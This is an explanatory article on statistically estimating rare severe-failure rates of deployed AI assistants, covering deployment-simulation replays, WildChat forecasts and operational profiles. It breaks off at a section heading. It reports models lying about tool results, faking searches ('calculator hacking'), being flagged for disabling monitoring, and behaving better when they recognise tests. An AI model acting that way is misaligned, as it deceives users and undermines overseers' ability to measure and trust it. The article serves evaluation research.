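# Sampling Test Prompts to Estimate Rare Severe Failures in Deployed AI Assistants

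## What is being estimated and why random tests miss it

The severe-failure rate of an AI assistant is the share of real-world conversations in which the assistant does something whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, such as describing a lethal drug dose as safe or encouraging a suicidal user. Developers want to know this rate before they release a model, and outside auditors want to check it. Both run the assistant on a set of test prompts, have a grader (a person or another model) decide which answers count as severe failures, and estimate the rate from the count. But severe failures are so rare in a good assistant that a test set of ordinary size will often produce none.

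An invented assistant shows the problem. Its traffic falls into three scenario types, meaning classes of conversation that an evaluator could sample separately.

| Scenario type | Share of traffic | Failure rate within the type | Contribution to the overall rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 98.9% | 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1% |
| Medication questions | 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 9% |
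| Acute crises | 0.1% | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 90% |

The contributions add up to 1.11 × 10⁻⁵, or about one conversation in 90,000. The evaluator does not know the failure rates and can grade 20,000 conversations. A random sample of that size contains about 20 crises, 200 medication questions and 19,780 other conversations, where severe failures almost never occur. The expected number of severe failures is 0.2 from the crises and 0.02 from everything else, or 0.22 in total. The chance that the test finds none is (1 − 1.11 × 10⁻⁵)²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 80%, even though the assistant would fail severely about eleven times a day if it handled a million conversations daily.

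Typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's plain-language account of the paper, published under the same title, describes a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) that seems ineffective after thousands of attempts in a test but works after a million in deployment. Even a much larger test can miss a rare failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI replayed old ChatGPT conversations with newer models to forecast how often those models would misbehave. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a million replays. The chance of seeing it at least once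 is just under 10%.

### Fixing the quantity

"How often does it fail?" has no answer until the evaluator has settled several things, and each can move the number a long way.

The estimated failure rate depends most obviously on the harm threshold. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for their potential to distort the user's picture of reality. A conversation counted as mild if the assistant let a minor factual error pass, and as severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Anthropic's summary of the study puts mild cases at about 1 in 60 conversations, moderate ones at 1 in 245 and severe ones at 1 in 1,300. Each conversation gets one level, so counting all three levels as failures gives a rate of roughly 1 in 46, which is 28 times the rate for severe cases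 alone. For conversations in which users hand their decisions over to the assistant, mild cases outnumber severe ones by more than a hundred to one.

A failure rate can be measured per turn (one answer by the assistant), per conversation or per user. Williams and colleagues report misbehaviour per 100,000 turns, and their graders judge only the final answer of each replayed conversation. If every turn failed independently with probability q, a conversation of k turns would contain a failure with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, or about kq when q is small. One failure per 100,000 turns would then mean that about one in 10,000 ten-turn conversations contained a failure. Independence is doubtful, because Sharma and colleagues found that most of their clusters of reality distortion escalated as the conversation went on. When failures are concentrated in some conversations like this, the same rate per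 turn means that fewer conversations contain one.

The same bunching means that a per-message rate can't be converted into a per-user rate without knowing how strongly the messages cluster by user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. (Both figures measure how often the situation arises, not how often ChatGPT handles it badly.) Gizmodo applied the percentages to OpenAI's own totals, including about 18 billion messages a week, and got 1.8 million messages and about 560,000 people, or about three flagged messages per flagged user. The totals also imply that the average user sends about 22 messages a week, so if flagged messages fell on users at random, about 0.22% of users would have sent one. The reported share is about a third of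 that. OpenAI rounds both percentages heavily, so the ratio is rough, but it clearly indicates that the same people send these messages repeatedly.

A rate per user also needs a time period, since a user who encounters no failure this week may encounter one later in the year. Rates per turn also change over time. For the typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues saw rates vary more within the life of a single model than between one model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) make that comparison less clear.

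The failure rate also depends on which system is tested. OpenAI describes routing sensitive ChatGPT conversations to safer models, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. A test that sends prompts directly to the model omits these safeguards, so it measures the failure rate of a different system from the one ChatGPT's users encounter.

The last element is the target distribution, the mix of conversations to which the rate refers. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT traffic from users who allow OpenAI to train on their data. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, outside developers' traffic and any conversation with a file attached, and they say that their rates best represent this filtered slice. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, though they acknowledge that adversaries adapt and that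 people put models to new uses. This assumption matters a great deal in the running example, where a rise in crises from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic would increase the overall rate from 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.11 × 10⁻⁵ with no change in the assistant.

The example takes the conversation as its unit, with one graded answer in each, and holds the traffic shares and safeguards constant.

### Which prompt arrives and which answer comes back

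Chance affects both which prompt a user sends and which of many possible answers the assistant gives, because the assistant picks its words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call these the two axes of safety evaluation and argue that most existing work explores only the prompts, taking one or a few answers to each.

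Jones and colleagues supply the term that joins the two. The elicitation probability of a prompt x, written e(x) here, is the chance that the assistant produces the failure when it answers x once. If D(x) is the probability that x arrives in real use, the severe-failure rate is the average of e(x) over the target distribution:

p = Σ D(x) · e(x)

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines the failure rate in the same form for school arithmetic problems, but a failure there is a wrong majority vote over several answers. Grouping the prompts by scenario type turns the sum into the one from the table: 0.989 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001 × 10⁻² = 1.11 × 10⁻⁵.

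A failure rate p of 1% in crises could mean that the assistant fails in one of every hundred answers to each crisis prompt, or that it fails every time on one crisis prompt in a hundred. A test that samples only one answer per prompt cannot distinguish these cases, because p is the same in both. The difference matters to developers because failures that always occur on a few prompts are much easier to find and fix.

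Angell and colleagues found evidence that low but non-zero elicitation probabilities are common, at least for requests that ask for harm outright. They gave 313 such requests, with no jailbreak, to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely next word at each step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

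None of these percentages is a severe-failure rate, because the requests came from a benchmark and were not weighted by how often users send them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) doesn't estimate that rate either. It fixes a single prompt and estimates the probability of failure over the model's possible continuations, which gives one value of e(x). Using that value to help estimate p also requires D(x).

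### Expected harm and the chance of at least one failure

The rate counts every failure above the threshold equally. Expected harm weights each failure by its severity before averaging, so it equals p times the average severity of a failure. The traffic that causes most of the failures may not cause most of the harm. Suppose a medication failure in the running example did twenty times as much damage as a crisis failure. Crises would still account for 90% of the failures, but medication questions would account for about two thirds of the harm, and an evaluator who cared about harm would want to spend more of the 20,000 conversations on medication questions.

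For a failure so bad that one is too many, the interesting number is the chance that it happens at all. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. Over n particular prompts it is 1 − ∏(1 − e(xᵢ)), that is, one minus the chance that every answer turns out fine. If the prompts arrive independently from the target distribution, averaging over which ones arrive gives

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the running example, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 62,000 conversations and is nearly 100% after a million. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. They approximate the chance of at least one failure by n times the failure probability, which equals 1. That product is the expected number of failures per day, and it approximates the chance of at least one only when it is well below 1. The actual chance here is 63%. *Rare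 Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* similarly argues that with more than a billion users running AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

This chance depends on n as much as on p, so it rises as an assistant gains users, even if the assistant itself doesn't change. After a million conversations, an assistant that fails once in 90,000 and one that fails once in 1,000 both have a chance of at least one failure very close to 100%, though the second does ninety times the damage if their failures are equally severe. The failure rate is therefore better for comparing models, and an evaluator who has a good estimate of it can compute the chance of at least one failure for any volume of traffic.

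### How far off a simple count is

Statisticians judge an estimation method by the estimates it would produce if the evaluator repeated the whole test many times. Bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true rate. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Relative error here means the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the true rate. It suits rare failures because an error of 10⁻⁵ is negligible when the true rate is 1% but as large as the rate itself when the true rate is 10⁻⁵.

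The simplest method draws n conversations at random, counts the failures and divides by n. Score each conversation 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. The average score is p, so the estimate has no bias. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and the mean of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives a relative error of

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The precision of the count depends mainly on np, the expected number of failures in the test, and hardly at all on the number of safe answers. When np = 0.222, the relative error is 212%.

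| Random conversations graded | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.22 | 80% | 212% |
| 90,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 360,000 | 4 | 2% | 50% |
| 9 million | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

Kim and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 10 million runs to estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ (a relative error of 10%).

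The estimate is unbiased, so it equals the true rate on average, but no single test of 20,000 conversations can give an estimate close to that rate. The only possible estimates are zero, 1 in 20,000, 2 in 20,000 and so on. The estimate is zero 80% of the time. About 18% of the time, the test finds one failure and the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is four and a half times too high. In the remaining 2% of cases, the estimate is at least nine times too high.

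A bigger test does not reduce bias. If the evaluator samples from a dataset whose publisher has removed all acute crises for privacy reasons, the estimate will converge on about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ as the sample grows, which is a tenth of the true rate.

### Two meanings of coverage

That dataset has poor scenario coverage, meaning it misses part of the target distribution and most of the failures in that part. Williams and colleagues use "coverage" in this sense when they criticize evaluation suites as too narrow. They argue that sampling from real traffic largely reduces the problem to drawing enough conversations and auditing them with enough sensitivity to detect failures.

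Kim and colleagues use the word for something else. Interval coverage is how often a confidence interval built by a given method contains the true rate, and when they compare sampling methods they plot only the settings whose intervals came within a percentage point of the promised 99%. The textbook 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does very badly here. After a test with no failures the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate. In the running example this happens in 80% of tests, which leaves a nominal 95% interval with an actual coverage of about 20%. (The rule of three, which sets an upper limit of about 3/n after a clean test, avoids this collapse.)

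Good statistical coverage and good coverage of situations do not guarantee each other. An evaluator could build flawless confidence intervals from the dataset without crises, but the failure rate they contain 95% of the time would be the rate for a world without crises.

### Four ways to choose the prompts

With the budget fixed at 20,000, an evaluator can improve on the simple count only if failures cluster in areas that can be identified in advance. Some evidence suggests they do. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Kim and colleagues traced 81% to 86% of a model's errors on some arithmetic templates to a single value in the problem. Failures are much more concentrated in the running example than in Sharma and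 colleagues' Claude data, which also concern a milder problem.

Naturalistic sampling draws test conversations at random from real use or the closest available substitute. The table above shows its limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts that limit at behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages for the replay experiments of Williams and colleagues.

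Stratified sampling draws a chosen number of conversations from each scenario type and weights the results by each type's share of traffic. This would let the evaluator grade thousands of crisis conversations instead of 20.

Risk-weighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, selects prompts likely to cause failures more often than they occur in use. It draws from an altered mix of prompts, called the proposal distribution, then weights each result to correct for the change. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares such methods with simple random and stratified sampling for language models that work on code, and gives a formula for each to estimate the failure rate in operation.

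Adversarial sampling searches for prompts that make the assistant fail. Because the probability of drawing each prompt is unknown, researchers cannot weight the results to estimate the failure rate in deployment. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, a GPT-5 model scored 91% compliance with the desired behaviour. The 9% failure rate is for conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to go wrong, and OpenAI warns that such rates do not represent average traffic.

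## Drawing test conversations at random from real use

With naturalistic sampling, the evaluator does not have to guess which situations will go wrong. If the test conversations come in the same proportions as real ones, the share that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in real use. An unreleased model has no users yet, so OpenAI takes its test conversations from the model already in service. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and they checked its forecasts against how the new models behaved after release.

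The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
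4. Fix a grading prompt for every category of misbehaviour and let a grader model label the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that category.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

Drawing messages uniformly makes a conversation with twenty user messages twenty times as likely to enter the test as a conversation with one. This is right for a rate per turn, which Williams and colleagues report. An evaluator who wants a rate per conversation should draw conversations uniformly and grade every reply in them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in July, describes a method in between, in which conversations are drawn uniformly but only the final reply is regenerated and labeled.

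### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven cover forbidden content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others cover dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The same graders label the forecasts and the outcomes, so the two can agree well even if the graders make mistakes.

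The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's summary of the work calls these forecasts pre-registered, although the team finished them after the model's release.

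Across 60 category-model pairs, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the categories range from about 2 to more than 300 cases per 100,000 turns, so any forecast that gets the order of magnitude right will correlate strongly with the outcome. A simple baseline is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the log-scale correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this baseline. The median errors are 1.47 and 1.53, respectively.

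| Category (cases per 100,000 turns) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Williams and colleagues' own test came to the same conclusion. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If a category has a forecast rate q, and K of N graded turns show the misbehaviour, the score is

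−[K log q + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the old model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that the simulation is better). The March forecasts had given p = 0.64 and the April ones 0.20. The final figure is higher than April's mainly because the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the naive forecast look worse than it was.

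This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. For a forecast that is off by a given factor, the penalty is proportional to the true rate, so a twofold error at 300 per 100,000 is penalised a hundred times as heavily as one at 3 per 100,000. Fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking therefore determine most of the result, and excluding only fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead on average. The test provides little evidence about self-harm or extremism, where the rates are lowest and a single failure may do the most damage.

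The simulation did better in categories whose real rate changed substantially. It came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only three of the other nine. Across all the releases, it predicted the direction of these larger changes correctly 84% of the time. For forbidden content alone, the figure was 92%, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts. The simulation also successfully forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which the old rate could not have predicted. But the comparison with the old rate favors the simulation in the group of 11, because a category enters that group only if the old rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. A developer also cannot know before release which categories will be in the group.

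The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 turns, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The old model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

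Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit in step 3 works. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search found it in a simulation of that release. But this was only one behaviour, and it was fairly common and the team already knew about it. A later search of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, though the search was reliable only for kinds that occurred in more than about 0.003% of turns.

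Some of the smaller misses are noise. A category at 5 per 100,000 produces about ten cases in 200,000 replays, so by the 1/√(np) rule its relative error is 32% even if the simulation is perfect. The running example's rate is lower, and 200,000 perfect replays would leave a relative error of 67%. Replaying real conversations can remove bias from the estimate, but it needs as many conversations as any other random sample for the same precision.

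### Splitting the error in two

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation treats the model differently from the live product, or because users of the new model have different conversations from users of the old one. Write r(X→Y) for the misbehaviour rate when model X answers messages from model Y's traffic, and r(X) for the rate when X serves its own users. For GPT-5.4 the ratio of the forecast to the truth is then a product of two ratios:

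r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The first ratio on the right compares GPT-5.4 replayed on its own traffic with GPT-5.4 in real use. The model and traffic are the same in both, so apart from sampling noise, any gap comes from the test environment. In the second ratio, only the traffic differs. The two effects can cancel, so if the environment halved the rate and the old traffic doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by accident.

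Williams and colleagues expected traffic to matter more than it did. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect environment the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They mainly suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since changed that.

A developer can measure the environment error before releasing a new model by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the failure rates with those recorded in real use. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, using GPT-5.5 as the current model. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the gaps for forbidden content were small enough to be noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were too large.

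OpenAI also used the replay of GPT-5.5 as a baseline. It forecast how GPT-5.6 would differ by comparing the two models' simulated results, rather than comparing GPT-5.6's simulated results with GPT-5.5's real ones. If a flaw in the simulated environment cuts both models' rates by a third, the ratio between them is still correct. The ratio can be wrong if the flaw affects the models differently. For example, a simulated search tool that behaves oddly might trigger calculator hacking in one model and have no effect on another.

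The resulting forecasts are more recent than any in the study. OpenAI predicted about 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. It also predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% and that bad replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI flagged changes that were significant at the 10% level and did not correct for testing many categories, so each unchanged category had up to a one in ten chance of being flagged. The predicted harassment rate is far below the 63.4 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues observed for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI had changed its simulation considerably between the two, so the figures do not establish a sevenfold improvement. Because of the same changes, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

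OpenAI's later reports do not consistently include forecasts from ChatGPT traffic. The model-safety chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on deliberately difficult prompts but no such forecast. The corresponding chapters of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026) do not list one either.

### Traffic that changes and traffic that is missing

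A replay estimates the rate for the weeks its conversations came from. The choice of weeks matters because the typical category's rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between models. For the categories whose rates changed most, the difference between models was larger than the weekly variation.

In the running example, suppose crises make up 0.08% of traffic in a quiet week and 0.12% in a bad one. The overall severe-failure rate is then 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ in the quiet week and 1.31 × 10⁻⁵ in the bad one. An evaluator who draws every conversation from the quiet week will get an estimate about 18% below the long-run rate. The usual standard error ignores variation between weeks, so it understates the uncertainty in the estimate.

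Drawing from many weeks averages out such swings, but older weeks may no longer resemble current use. Williams and colleagues drew from long windows and later concluded that the most recent traffic might have worked better. Neither long nor recent windows help when a new model adds a feature. If GPT-5.2 had no way to send email, its traffic contains no requests to send email, and replaying it will not show how a successor handles them. The team notes the same limit in its own results, which cover successive models in one family and are weak evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do.

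Williams and colleagues excluded employee traffic and the coding agent Codex from the pool, along with the business accounts, temporary chats and file attachments mentioned earlier. They studied only the "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 also left out conversations that included anything other than text.

Leaving out traffic biases the estimate if the missing conversations fail more or less often than the rest, and there is reason to think they do. A user in crisis may well choose a temporary chat because it leaves no history. Suppose the pool holds 80% of all conversations in the running example but only half of the crises, while medication questions keep their 1% share. Crises then make up 0.0625% of the pool, so an evaluator who replayed it perfectly would find a failure rate of about 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, a third below the true 1.11 × 10⁻⁵, and might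 not notice the error.

The developer should therefore state which traffic the forecast covers. If privacy rules prevent it from replaying the excluded conversations, it may still be able to count them by product and rough topic. Those counts would at least show whether dangerous conversations are more common in the excluded traffic than in the rest.

### Replaying one reply

Each replay produces a single new reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the user was responding to those. If the new model would have handled the first few turns differently, the conversation might never have reached the chosen message.

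This matters most for failures that build up over a conversation. A new model that agrees a little too readily with a user's suspicions could, over twenty turns, help the user talk themselves into a delusion. In the replay, the first nineteen turns come from a more sceptical predecessor, and the new model adds one slightly too agreeable reply, which a grader would probably pass. Sharma and colleagues found that most clusters of reality distortion escalated over a conversation, which suggests that such cases are real.

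Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. The split of errors above partly supports this finding. GPT-5.4's own traffic contains its earlier replies and GPT-5.2's traffic does not, so any effect of replies inherited from GPT-5.2 is part of the traffic error, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. But this result covers only 20 categories, graded on the final reply alone, and two models that behave similarly. Longer simulations also need a second model to play the user, which adds errors of its own.

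### Simulating tools

An assistant that can act may take hundreds of steps in a single reply, such as reading files, running code, and sending requests over a network. The evaluator cannot restore every outside system to its state during the original conversation, and running an untested model on the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues use another language model to simulate tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, so a command that had already run could return the same result. It also had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. To measure realism, the team showed a GPT-5.4 judge the real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without these resources,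 the judge picked the simulated session as real 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the simulated sessions look realistic to that judge, although they won somewhat less often in later tests (42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra). But a judge that cannot tell the sessions apart may still miss a difference that affects rare behaviour. Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct check, and when the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates were close to the real ones.

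The Astra test applied this method to serious misbehaviour. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 internal coding tasks and counted actions flagged at severity 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags (0.063%) and Sol 73 (0.135%). If the models were equally prone to these actions and the flags were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about twice in 10,000 tests, so the comparison is quite reliable. The absolute rates apply only to OpenAI's staff, whose work differs from that of outside customers, as OpenAI points out.

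### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which biases the evaluator's count of failures downwards.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by showing whole conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each one was real use or an evaluation. The copy classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for traditional evaluations, which included school mathematics competitions, coding benchmarks and tests for scheming. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

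Some sets of hand-picked prompts are less affected. OpenAI notes that many of its own targeted evaluations also come from real traffic and largely avoid the problem. Being able to spot a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of the scheming tests.

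The replayed conversations raised fewer suspicions than real ones. Tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last looked at it, can make a model suspect a test. A commenter on the forum post by Williams and colleagues thinks this explains the lower rate in simulations that do not imitate tools.

The estimate is biased if the model suspects a test at different rates in replayed and real conversations. Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test, and suspects one in a share a of replayed conversations and a share b of real ones, regardless of topic. The test then measures (1 − a)/(1 − b) times the true rate. For 5.1% and 5.4%, this factor is almost exactly 1. OpenAI's simulation of Astra is more troubling, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions,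 which came from a mixture of models. Setting a to 9.6% and b to 0.76% would give a factor of 0.91, or an underestimate of 9%. After OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, but this check cannot catch suspicions that a model does not write down.

The average recognition rate over all conversations can also be low even when the assistant recognises many of the dangerous ones as tests. In the running example, suppose the assistant recognises 60% of replayed crises as tests and behaves perfectly in those, but recognises no other replay and never suspects a test in real use. It would recognise only 0.06% of all replayed conversations, which an evaluator might reasonably dismiss. Yet the measured failure rate would fall to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, less than half the true rate. An evaluator looking for rare failures should therefore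 measure recognition separately within the dangerous scenario types.

### A public substitute for private traffic

Outside auditors usually have no access to a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publish their chats. Williams's team drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to every one.

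The average forecast from WildChat missed the real ChatGPT rate by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are surprisingly good for conversations that were two or three years old. But forecasts with errors this large would be a weak basis for deciding whether a model that fails once in 90,000 conversations meets a limit of one in 100,000.

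A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), puts WildChat's errors at 1.86 times those of private traffic, a less favourable result than the ratio of about 1.4 implied by the paper's two averages. The post and the paper also differ on how much an auditor loses by not seeing the model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rises from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. Sheahan and Carroll explain that they analysed additional models, and their set of five includes o3 and the original GPT-5. Their list of categories also differs slightly, with 19 entries instead of 20.

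The post also shows that WildChat was less accurate for agentic work, in which the assistant uses tools or carries out a task in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll picked out six categories that they considered closest to such work, including lying about tools and claiming to have completed unfinished work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure must be on a different scale from the averages above, because six errors of that size would push the average for misaligned behaviour far beyond 4. Sheahan and Carroll call it a "raw" error, and it probably lacks the paper's adjustment for categories with few or no cases. A separate statistical test also found that WildChat did significantly worse in the agentic categories.

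This is expected given the data. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. People who know their chats will become public may also avoid sensitive subjects. If crises made up 0.01% of WildChat instead of the running example's 0.1%, replaying it would give an estimated failure rate of about 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the true rate.

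WildChat is more useful for comparing models, because every model faces the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the same tendency may lead to both everyday and high-stakes failures, or that Petri's overall score may itself depend largely on everyday failures. If the second explanation is right, an auditor can learn little about severe failures from the agreement between the rankings.

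### Before any traffic exists

A developer launching its first assistant has no conversations with an earlier model to sample, and those in WildChat may be very different from the ones its users will have. Software engineers have long faced the same problem, and John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories described a solution in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). An operational profile lists the things a system will do in use and gives a probability for each. Testers choose test cases in those proportions, so that the failure rate in testing approximates the failure rate in real use.

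Musa builds the profile from the top down. The developer first lists the kinds of customer who will acquire the system, then the groups of users among them, the modes in which the system can run, and the functions users need in each mode. Finally, the developer breaks the functions into specific operations that testers can run. Multiplying the shares along each branch gives the probability of each operation.

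For an assistant, the final entries would be scenario types. Suppose the developer in the running example expects 90% of conversations to come from the general public and 10% from the staff of medical clinics. It estimates that medication questions will make up 0.5% of the public's conversations and 5.5% of the clinics', so their overall share is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5% = 1%. If acute crises make up 0.11% of the public's conversations and 0.01% of the clinics', their overall share is 0.1%. These shares match the example's first table, but here they are calculated from assumptions that someone can check one at a time.

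The estimates can come from a trial with a small group of users, from the records of a service that the assistant will replace, or from published figures such as OpenAI's counts of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The developer also needs prompts for each scenario type, and can search WildChat for them or ask pharmacists and crisis counsellors to write them. Models can more easily recognise prompts written to order as tests, so the estimate of the failure rate can be biased even if every share in the profile is correct.

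Some shares need more careful estimates than others because errors in them change the estimated failure rate more. If the developer sets the share of medication questions three times too high and reduces the share of ordinary use to compensate, the estimated failure rate rises from 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.31 × 10⁻⁵. The same mistake with crises raises it to 3.11 × 10⁻⁵. The developer does not yet know the failure rates, but it can try plausible ones and vary each share in turn to see which shares affect the estimate most.

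Once the assistant has users, the developer can replace the guesses with counts. Situations are much more common than failures, so counting them takes far less data than estimating the failure rate. A million conversations would contain only about 11 severe failures but about 1,000 crises, enough to estimate the share of crises to within about 3% if the conversations are automatically sorted by topic and the sorting is accurate.

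## Sampling more heavily from dangerous scenario types

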